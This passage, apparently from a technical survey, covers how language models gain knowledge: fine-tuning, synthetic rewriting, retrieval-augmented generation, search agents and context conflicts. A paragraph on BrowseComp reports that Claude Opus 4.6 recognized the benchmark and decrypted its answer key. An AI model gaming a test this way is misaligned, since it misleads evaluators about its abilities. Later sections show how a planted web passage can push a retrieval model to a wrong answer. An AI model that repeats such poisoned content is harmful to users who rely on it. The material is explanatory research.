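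On news articles, Guo and colleagues found that forcing the shared weights to be identical lowered ROUGE-1 from 39.81 to 39.51, slightly below the 39.56 of the summarizer trained on summaries alone. Sharing the attention and the layers closest to the words, instead of those furthest away, lowered it to 39.32. These differences are small, but they suggest that a poor choice of what to share can cancel the benefit of the extra tasks.

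An extra task can also help in one setting and hurt in another. When Dinan and colleagues added questions about Wikipedia paragraphs to their selector's training, its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 25.5% on familiar topics but fell from 23.7% to 22.9% on new ones.

### Training on many tasks at once

T5 simplified multi-task training by giving every task the same form. Each input begins with a label such as "summarize:", and each output is text, so one generation loss covers all the tasks. Developers choose how many training examples each task contributes instead of setting λ. In the T5 experiments, training on a mixture of tasks did worse than pretraining followed by training on one task. Training on a single task after the mixture largely closed the gap.

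ExT5, a 2021 successor to T5, mixed 107 labelled tasks into pretraining and outperformed it on several benchmarks. Its developers found it hard to predict which tasks would work well together, but using a very large number of them helped.

Instruction tuning replaces the labels with requests in ordinary language. FLAN, a 2021 model with 137 billion weights, learned from more than 60 datasets rewritten this way and became better at kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on. Much smaller models became worse at unfamiliar kinds of tasks, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity. Instruction tuning is now a standard step in building a chatbot.

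### Training on new documents

Developers can add facts to a model by continuing to pretrain it on new documents, but *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found this ineffective for a small specialized collection. It proposes first using a language model to turn the collection into a much larger one. This proposal fits the experiments with invented biographies, where varied wording made the facts usable.

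One such method, EntiGraph, extracts the people, places and other entities from a document and has a language model write about how they relate. Twenty entities form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can yield a lot of text. According to *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), EntiGraph's accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Further gains therefore require rapidly growing amounts of text. *AFCS* (2026) instead selects individual facts from the source, then generates text about them.

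A rewrite can make facts easier for a model to learn even if it adds no information, but the rewriting model may also add facts of its own. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) calls this an open question and limits the problem by pretraining the rewriter on the same collection that it rewrites. It also cites an experiment in which a model with 3 billion weights improved after training on documents from a generator trained only on that model's own pretraining text. So outside knowledge can't be the only reason that synthetic text helps.

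Rewriting can't make up for poor sources. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) continued the pretraining of a model with 7 billion weights on Portuguese text. Rewriting high-quality documents raised the model's average score on 44 tasks by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for low-quality documents. Scores on general knowledge sometimes fell slightly, possibly because the rewriting distorted facts.

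A cheaper option is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights alone. The most common kind, LoRA, replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the adapter has 128,000, or 0.8% as many. Developers can remove it later to recover the original model, but while it is in use it can still disrupt what the model had learned.

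### New facts can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this disruption in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. They used short questions made from triples, such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, with varying example questions in the prompt, to find out which answers it could already give. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer.

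They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions without giving it any documents. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer with the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, they did a lot. A simple formula fitted the results well:

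accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model answers correctly, each divided by the total number of training facts. If half the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the rest, its score should fall to 36.4%.

In the most extreme case, the model was trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on test questions that the original model had answered reliably was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. These new errors are hallucinations in the question-answering sense, meaning false answers. They also occurred, less often, on relations not in the training set. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that later experiments found similar effects in long answers and in instruction tuning.

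However, it is better to keep some facts that the model doesn't reliably get right. Training on facts it got right some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it always got right.

### Why the facts are lost

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and varied which weights they trained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. The last column covers facts outside the training set that the model could state before training.

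| Training | New facts | Known facts, in training | Known facts, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only, all weights | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Known and new facts, attention layers | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

The model kept the old facts when the training set contained no new ones, so fine-tuning itself did little harm. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model hardly learned the new ones. This option suits developers who want to teach a format and don't need to add facts.

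Kaplan and colleagues used another auxiliary loss to help a model learn new facts without losing old ones. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued training with new facts, adding a KL loss that penalized the model when its probabilities moved away from the copy's. This method, called self-distillation, cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. LoRA and other methods that restrict changes to the weights worked much less well.

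They also tested whether the model forgot facts simply because it had run out of capacity. The model forgot almost nothing after learning a million facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42", but when the facts were about invented places with realistic names, it forgot much more as their number grew. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This is strong evidence that new facts interfere with similar old ones, as Rome did with Paris in the simple table of weights. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

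The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, but self-distillation also reduced forgetting on more realistic data. With 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard training and 1.7 points with self-distillation.

### Updating a model repeatedly

A model that has to stay current needs repeated updates, and each one can erase what the model learned from earlier ones. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained compressed models on several sets of facts in sequence. After five further updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set. Rehearsal, which mixes a sample of the earlier material into each update, raised this to 84.8%.

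Even with rehearsal, a model that learned 3,000 facts in sequence recalled 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for a model that learned them all at once. In another run, which used rehearsal over six updates, later updates taught the model less than earlier ones, and its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 13.7 points.

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to add far more, about 170,000 news articles from June and July 2025, after the training cutoff of their Qwen3 models. RING copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains only the copy on the articles. For each token, a small router chooses between the original layers and the copy. Next, the model learns to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for reproducing the right passage and for answering correctly.

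The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about the news in English.

| Training | 8 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| LoRA adapter | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| All weights | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| RING | 35.1 | 41.2 |

In the smaller model, rewarding only the format and the answer gave 32.2% accuracy, so the reward for the passage added about 3 points. The passage reward plays the same role as the loss for choosing the wizard's sentence. Without reinforcement learning, accuracy was 28.4%, which suggests that the model had stored many facts that it could not yet retrieve. RING also reduced forgetting. As the number of articles added in sequence grew from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with ordinary training fell from about 27% to 12%, while accuracy with RING stayed above 30%.

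Even so, the larger RING model answered most of the questions wrong, even though it had trained on every article the questions came from. The best system that searched the articles did better than RING in three of the four combinations of model size and language. Xu and colleagues note that RING needs more training whenever the facts change, and that the passages it writes from memory can be distorted, so a user can't treat them as quotations from a source.

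## Retrieved text: searching for what the input lacks

Retrieval lets a model use last month's news without being trained on it. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the input, and the model writes its output from the input and those passages. The passages are the added knowledge, K, so the model's weights don't need to change. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents retrieval as a remedy for "insufficient information" in the input. Yu and colleagues make the same argument in different words.

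In 2020, retrieval allowed a model with 770 million weights to beat one with 11 billion that answered without retrieved text. Current models often search several times to answer one question, and the best of them answer about nine in ten questions on a hard test of web research. They still depend on someone having written the fact down correctly where the search program can find it.

### Finding the passages

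Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name, RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and indexed them in advance. For each question, a program scored the passages by how well they matched it and passed the best few to the model.

The older way to score a passage is to count the words it shares with the question. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give the standard formula, BM25:

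score(X, d) = sum, over every word t in both X and d, of IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / [f + k × (1 − b + b × L)]

Here f is the number of times word t occurs in passage d, and L is the passage's length divided by the average passage length. IDF(t) is large for words that few passages contain, and k and b are settings. With k = 1 and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once and 1.5 for a word that occurs three times, so each further occurrence adds less to the score.

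Suppose someone asks "Who played drums in Silkworm?" and "Silkworm" has an IDF of 8. One passage says that Michael Dahlquist was the drummer of the band Silkworm. It contains "drummer" but not "drums", so its score is 8 if we ignore common words. A passage on silk farming that mentions the silkworm three times scores 12, so it ranks higher.

Comparing vectors can avoid this mistake. Lewis and colleagues used a retriever called DPR, in which one BERT network turns the question into a vector and another does the same for each passage. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the question's. If the question's vector is (2, 1), the band passage's is (1, 1) and the silk passage's is (1, 0), the passages score 3 and 2. A softmax turns these scores into retrieval probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. An approximate search finds the highest scores without comparing the question with all 21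 million passages.

Replacing DPR's vectors with BM25 lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.0% to 31.8%. This comparison somewhat favors DPR, which had been trained on questions from that dataset. But BM25 also did about eight points worse on WebQuestions, which DPR had not trained on. BM25 was slightly better for checking claims against Wikipedia (75.1% to 74.5%), perhaps because those claims consist largely of names, which seldom have synonyms.

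### Generating from several passages

The search may return the wrong passage first, so RAG considers several. Let K₁ to Kₙ be the top passages. The probability of an output is

P(Y | X) ≈ p(K₁ | X) × P(Y | X, K₁) + … + p(Kₙ | X) × P(Y | X, Kₙ)

In each term, the first factor is the probability of retrieving the passage and the second is the probability of generating the output from the question and that passage. Suppose the model gives "Michael Dahlquist" a probability of 0.9 given the band passage and 0.01 given the silk passage. The total is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.66.

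The search is trained with the same formula. If the band passage's retrieval probability rises from 0.73 to 0.9, the answer's probability rises to 0.81 and the loss falls from 0.42 to 0.21. Training therefore raises the retrieval probability of passages that make the correct answer more likely, even if nobody has marked which passages are relevant. Lewis and colleagues trained only the question network, because changing the passage network would mean recomputing the index. Training the question network added about three points on Natural Questions.

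A second version, RAG-Token, averages over the passages again for every token. Lewis and colleagues show why this can help with a task based on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the model receives an answer, such as "Hemingway", and writes the clue. One retrieved passage mentions *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. Let each title count as one token, and suppose that each passage gives its own title a probability of 0.9 and the other title 0.1. If both passages are equally probable, a clue naming both books gets

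- one passage for the whole output: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- a fresh average for each token: (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.25

In the real system, each passage mattered most at the first word of its title. After that, the weights of the passages evened out, and the generator could finish the title by itself. Given "The Sun" and no passages, it still produced "The Sun Also Rises". So the title was already stored in the model's parameters, and the passage prompted the model to use it.

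### Fusion-in-decoder and RETRO

RAG processes one passage at a time and averages the resulting predictions. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) also encode each passage separately, joined to the question, but their decoder attends to the vectors of all the passages at once. They therefore call the method fusion-in-decoder. The decoder can combine a name from one passage with a date from another in a single prediction.

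Encoding the passages separately takes much less computation than encoding them as one text, because a transformer's encoder compares every token in its input with every other. For 100 passages of 250 tokens, separate encoding takes 100 × 250², or about 6 million, comparisons, while a single text of 25,000 tokens would take 625 million. This made it practical to use many passages, and going from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA.

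Both systems search once, before the model starts to write. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which searches again after every 64 tokens. It looks for stored passages similar to the 64 tokens just written and retrieves each one together with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. Some of the model's layers have an extra attention step over this material, so the continuation of a similar passage can influence what the model writes next.

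RETRO resembles kNN-LM, which looks up similar contexts for each token, but it needs far less storage. An index of Wikipedia takes 15 terabytes with kNN-LM and 215 gigabytes with RETRO, mainly because RETRO stores one vector for every 64 tokens instead of one for each token. Developers can also add RETRO's extra layers to an already trained language model and train only those layers, which make up less than 10% of the weights in the largest version.

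### What the first systems gained

The table gives the percentage of answers that match exactly. The TriviaQA figures come from the test set on which T5 had its best closed-book score.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion weights, no documents | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-3, no documents | 29.9 | 71.2 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 68.0 |
| RETRO's base model, no documents | 30.4 | – |
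| RETRO, 7.5 billion weights | 45.5 | – |
| Fusion-in-decoder, 770 million weights | 51.4 | 80.1 |

The two rows for RETRO are the fairest comparison, since the models are nearly the same size and had similar training. Retrieval added 15 points. GPT-3 did better than RAG on TriviaQA without retrieving any documents, so a large enough memory could already make up for the lack of retrieval on quiz questions.

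Izacard and Grave also compared storing facts in T5's weights with storing them as text, using about the same number of bytes for each. Their 770-million-weight model, with plain BM25 search over Wikipedia, scored 44.1% on Natural Questions, against 36.6% for the 11-billion-weight T5 without retrieval. At least in 2020, text held more usable facts per byte than weights did.

RAG did not rely on the retrieved passages alone. It correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from Natural Questions whose answers appeared in none of those passages, whereas a system that can only copy answers from passages would get none of them right.

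For longer outputs, Lewis and colleagues compared RAG with BART, the same generator without retrieval. On questions that call for a full sentence, RAG scored 2.6 points higher in both BLEU and ROUGE. Asked to define the middle ear, BART wrote that it lies "between the middle ear and the nose", while RAG correctly placed it on the inner side of the eardrum. People who compared 452 pairs of the quiz clues judged RAG's clue more factual in 42.7% of cases and BART's in 7.1%, a much clearer result than the small differences in overlap scores.

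Borgeaud and colleagues measured how much retrieval helped RETRO predict several kinds of text. It helped least on summaries written to contain only information from the source article, where the input was already enough. It helped far more on Wikipedia articles, partly because RETRO copied near-duplicates from its database. But retrieval also helped at every model size on articles written or heavily edited after the database was complete, so copying can't explain the whole gain.

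### Retrieved texts as templates

Retrieval can supply wording as well as facts. Borgeaud and colleagues describe translation systems from 2018 that looked for a stored sentence close to the new one and used its translation as a guide. The systems measured closeness by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence into the other.

Suppose the input is "The museum opens at nine" and the collection contains "The museum closes at nine" with the translation "Le musée ferme à neuf heures". The English sentences differ by one word, so the system only has to replace "ferme" with "ouvre". According to Lewis and colleagues, such retrieve-and-edit methods worked well in translation and in turning sentences into formal commands. But they depend on a close match, and any detail the system fails to change becomes an error. If the input were "The museum opens at ten", a translation that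 kept "neuf" would be fluent but give the wrong time.

A template shows how an output of this kind usually looks, but it is a poor source of missing facts, such as when a particular museum opens. The same is true of a finished example that a user puts in a chatbot's prompt.

### When one search is not enough

The search part of the FACTS suite includes the example "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?", which is difficult for the same reason as the question about the birthplace of *Blade Runner*'s director. The passage that gives John Lennon's birthplace may not mention Ono, and searching for "John Lennon birthplace" requires already knowing that he is the spouse.

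Retrieving more passages helps only if that one happens to be among them. HippoRAG 2 gets around this with a graph built in advance, but a more general solution is to let the model read the first result before it writes the next query:

K₁ = search(q₁), where the model writes q₁ from X

K₂ = search(q₂), where the model writes q₂ from X and K₁

Y = the answer, which the model writes from X, K₁ and K₂

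For a famous couple, the model can skip the first search because the marriage is in its weights. Cheng and colleagues therefore wrote 932 questions of this type about less prominent people and things. In early tests, Gemini models answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it, so they evidently did not use the search tool well.

Other questions in the suite need several separate facts. To answer one of them, the model has to add up the birth years of three boxers. Two are identified only by nationality and the Olympic Games they attended, and the third by an opponent he beat, so the model has to find their names before it can look up the dates.

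### Learning to search

Current search agents repeat this loop as many times as they need. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes a simple version. The model can send up to three queries at a time, reads the returned passages, reasons about them, and then searches again or answers. A step limit prevents endless searching.

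Developers train such agents mostly by reinforcement learning. In one common method, GRPO, the model attempts each question several times and a program checks the final answers. An attempt then gets credit according to

credit = its reward − average reward of all attempts at the question

Each attempt's credit is its reward minus the average reward for the group, often divided by how much the rewards vary. If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Before any division, the right attempts get a credit of +0.75 and the others −0.25. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely, including their search queries, so nobody has to write example queries by hand. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

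The credit is also crude, because a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the answer. *CRISP* (2026) tries to separate the critical steps from the redundant ones. It used 15.1% fewer rounds than ordinary reinforcement learning on one benchmark and 33.2% fewer on another, without lowering accuracy. A method that cut rounds more aggressively saved another five on the first benchmark but lost 6.3 points of accuracy.

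Good training questions are hard to write because they must require several searches but have only one answer. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, start with clues that together identify the answer, then replace each clue with an indirect reference that requires its own search. They keep the chain of evidence to check that no other answer fits.

Training an agent on the live web is slow and expensive because a single attempt can take hundreds of searches. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues instead built local collections that include the pages an agent is likely to look for. Waiting time fell from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds per attempt, and search costs fell from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained on these collections did as well on the live web as agents trained on it.

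### Scores with search

In the search part of FACTS, every model uses the same search engine. The first three columns of figures are percentages, as in the closed-book table.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
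| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 23.5 | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 | 3.4 |

Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. The model would score close to zero from memory on the rest, so search accounts for nearly all of its 60% score. Search would help less on ordinary questions, because the model could already answer many of them from memory.

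The models' scores also differ less here than in the closed-book part of the suite. The 15 models ranged from about 16% to 76% closed-book and from 60% to 84% with search. GPT-5 mini rose from near the bottom of the closed-book ranking to the middle of this one. The two parts use different questions, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model that searches well needs fewer memorized facts.

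Search helps less when a question mainly requires reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, while GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.4% to 52.2% (R&D World, 2026). Such tools often include code execution, so search may not account for all of the improvement.

BrowseComp is a harder test of search itself. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find, because the evidence is scattered over many web pages. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 91.5% for that model, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, measured 89.0% for Claude Opus 5 in August 2026 with up to 25 rounds of search.

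Several agents working together can do better than one. R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% with a single agent and 93.3% with several. Small models have also become good at this. Bathys reached 80.5% with 27 billion weights and 66.5% with 9 billion, although both versions could check their work and try again.

These scores may be somewhat too high, because a model can sometimes find an answer key instead of doing the kind of search the test was meant to measure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to the questions have leaked onto the web through papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

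In BrowseComp-Plus, every model searches the same fixed collection of documents instead of the live web. The collection includes supporting documents that people have checked and misleading ones that look relevant. In *CAFE* (2026), an older model with 7 billion weights answered only 4.4% of these questions correctly, and 7.7% after training to search. The 9-billion-weight Bathys was tested on a different benchmark, so comparing their scores gives only a rough measure of progress.

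### Putting whole documents in the prompt

Searching a 300-page contract may be unnecessary. Current models accept prompts of up to about a million tokens, so a user can paste in the whole contract and ask a question. This avoids the risk that a search program will leave out the relevant clause. The model can also compare distant parts of the document, which is difficult when the prompt contains only a few passages.

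Models used to handle long prompts unreliably, but they have improved quickly. OpenAI tests models by hiding eight similar items in a long text and asking for a particular one. On texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. But finding a planted item is easier than drawing a conclusion from the whole text.

A more realistic test uses questions from BrowseComp and puts the documents in the prompt, so the model only has to read them. GPT-5.2 answered 92.0% correctly with 128,000 tokens (LLM Stats, *BrowseComp Long Context 128k*) and 89.8% with twice as many (LLM Stats, *BrowseComp Long Context 256k*). Since the model is the same, this small drop of 2.2 points is a reasonable measure of how much the extra length reduces its accuracy. The test does not show that a long prompt beats a search, because someone had already collected documents that contain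 the answers.

A fair comparison would give a model the same collection through both retrieval and a long prompt, but large collections don't fit in a prompt. The Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues used contain about 2.1 billion words, thousands of times more than the longest prompt. Long prompts also cost more. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a full prompt costs about $10, although repeated text can be cheaper. Twenty retrieved passages of 100 words each cost about 3 cents. An agent that reads dozens of pages costs somewhere in between.

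Long prompts and retrieval therefore suit different jobs, and many systems combine them. For example, when GPT-6 Astra fills its prompt during a long programming task, it can keep notes and search the earlier text for a requirement or test result missing from the notes.

### Delay, upkeep and bad sources

Searching a local index is fast. RETRO needed 10 milliseconds to search a database of nearly two trillion tokens, though the index took up 93 terabytes. Web searches take longer, and an agent has to wait for one result before it can write the next query. Search fees are small. One commercial service charged $4 per 1,000 requests in October 2026, as Sutter (2026) reports in *Exa 3.0 Search API Tops Perplexity, Brave and Parallel on 8 Benchmarks*. Most of the expense probably comes from the text the model has to read.

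Adding a document to an index is much cheaper than training a model on it. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) counts this among the main advantages of the method. But someone has to do it. Lewis and colleagues tested RAG on 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from each date:

| Question about | 2016 index | 2018 index |
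|---|---|---|
| Leaders in 2016 | 70% | 12% |
| Leaders in 2018 | 4% | 68% |

Replacing the index updated the model's answers without any training. If a company doesn't update its index, the model will give confident but outdated answers, for example about people who left two years ago. Replacing the network that computes the vectors takes more work, because every passage then needs a new vector.

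An index also makes it easier to delete information. If a document contains private data, its owner can remove it from the database, which is hardly possible with facts stored in a model's weights. Borgeaud and colleagues warn that until the document is removed, a model with direct access to the text may copy it word for word.

A retrieved passage can also be false, by accident or because someone planted it. Suppose a fan page names the wrong drummer for Silkworm and repeats the words of the question so closely that it scores 4, ahead of the band passage with 3 and the silk passage with 2. The softmax gives the three passages probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the model, given only the fan page, is as likely to repeat the drummer's name as it is when given only the band passage, the probability of "Michael Dahlquist" falls from 0.66 to 0.23, and the wrong name gets 0.60. Anyone who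 can publish a web page can try to plant such a passage, without access to the model or its training data.

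## Whether the model uses the knowledge it is given

A good passage can improve an answer, and a planted one can ruin it, only if the model's output depends on the passage. The tests with scrambled knowledge graphs showed that a higher score doesn't prove this dependence. In 2021, a leading question-answering system wrote answers that were about as good with random passages as with retrieved ones. Current models, by contrast, usually follow a passage even when it is false, and many give a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages don't contain the right answer.

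### Random passages

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that gives paragraph-long answers to questions such as "Why are almost all boats white?" The questions came from ELI5, a collection based on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A search program found seven Wikipedia passages for each question, and a model with 486 million weights wrote the answer. The system ranked first on the public leaderboard.

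They then ran the same trained system with random Wikipedia passages in place of the retrieved ones:

| Measure | Retrieved passages | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 24.42 | 24.20 |
| Answers that human judges preferred (27% were ties) | 40% | 33% |
| Nouns and numbers in the answer that also occur in the retrieved passages, but not in the question | 34.4% | 31.7% |

ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. It is a poor measure of long answers. An answer that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, while RAG scored 16.1. The new system scored 24.4 and the longest human answer 21.2, although people preferred the human answer by 68% to 14%. Equal ROUGE-L scores are therefore weak evidence. But the human judges also saw little difference, so the system probably made hardly any use of its passages.

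The dataset did little to make the model use the retrieved passages. About 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model's weights could already hold an answer. The human answers also shared few words with the passages, so training hardly rewarded the model for using them. Short factual questions are different, because the answer is often a phrase in the passage.

Another way to measure use is to mark which parts of the passages an answer draws on. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, define two scores:

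utilization = length of the text used / length of all the passages

completeness = length of the relevant text used / length of all the relevant text

Suppose the passages have ten sentences of equal length, four of them relevant, and the answer uses three sentences, two of them relevant. Utilization is then 30% and completeness 50%. The last row of the table above shows the weakness of such scores. Answers written from random passages contained almost as many words from the retrieved passages as answers written from the retrieved passages themselves, even though the model had never seen the retrieved passages when it wrote from random ones.

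Random passages are therefore a better test, provided they are about as long as the retrieved text. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the amount of text instead of its relevance. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) first used irrelevant text about a quarter as long as the retrieved text, then rebuilt the test with both at about 2,000 characters.

### Sufficient context

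If an answer is wrong, either the passages lacked the information or the model failed to use it. To separate these cases, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question's context as sufficient if it supports at least one plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient. The supported answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer.

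The automatic rater is Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with instructions and one example. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the context contained the known answer.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026), a model with 7 billion weights received passages containing the answers to questions it couldn't answer alone, and got only 14.6% right. But a passage qualified if it contained the answer's words, and the collection covered just 2% of Wikipedia, so some passages may have mentioned the right name or year without answering the question. The model was also heavily compressed, and only exact matches counted.

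The automatic rater judged that 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a dataset of questions that require several facts, lacked sufficient context. A bad search program can't explain this, because the passages come with the dataset. Yet on the three datasets that Joren and colleagues used, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context.

Some of these answers are luck. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and "Which band has more members, Chvrches or Goodbye Mr. Mackenzie?" has only two likely answers. In other cases, the model's weights supply what the passages lack. For example, one question is about the role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model can answer if its weights store those roles. Models also correctly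 answered some questions that they had got wrong without any passages, presumably because the passages supplied part of the answer. A few more are due to the rater's mistakes.

The same models often gave wrong answers when they should have declined. Passages made them decline less:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
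| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop is welcome, since the passages let the models answer more questions. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any added text, even insufficient text, makes a model more confident. The incentive to guess in closed-book tests also applies here.

### When a passage contradicts the weights

If the passage and the model's weights support the same answer, that answer doesn't show which one the model used, so researchers make the two conflict. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany", so it was using its weights.

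They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If 20% of the answers are the original and 50% are the substitute, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. It excludes the other 30%, which match neither. A T5 model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

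A high ratio isn't always bad, because a model that answers "Germany" is historically correct. Swapping names also makes some passages odd. People judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, so it may have been reasonable for a model to rely less on the altered ones.

Newer models follow false statements far more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, and gave them one false sentence with each. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns cover 100 of the questions.

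| Model | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

For most of these models, the instruction mattered most. How well known a fact was also made a difference once a model had committed to an answer. In that case, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer for 94.6% of the obscure facts and 71.0% of the well-known ones.

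Some of this deference is reasonable, since GPT-5.5 alone answered only 62% of the questions correctly. But in a version where the prompt merely reminded it of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly, so a planted passage is dangerous even when the model can answer correctly without it.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to answer from their weights more often, as T5 had. But rewording the question, for example as "Of course, the capital of Poland is", changed the share of answers that came from the weights by up to 95 percentage points in the same model. Further training after pretraining raised that share by 21 points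 in one family of models and lowered it by 13 in another. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of how a model generally behaves.

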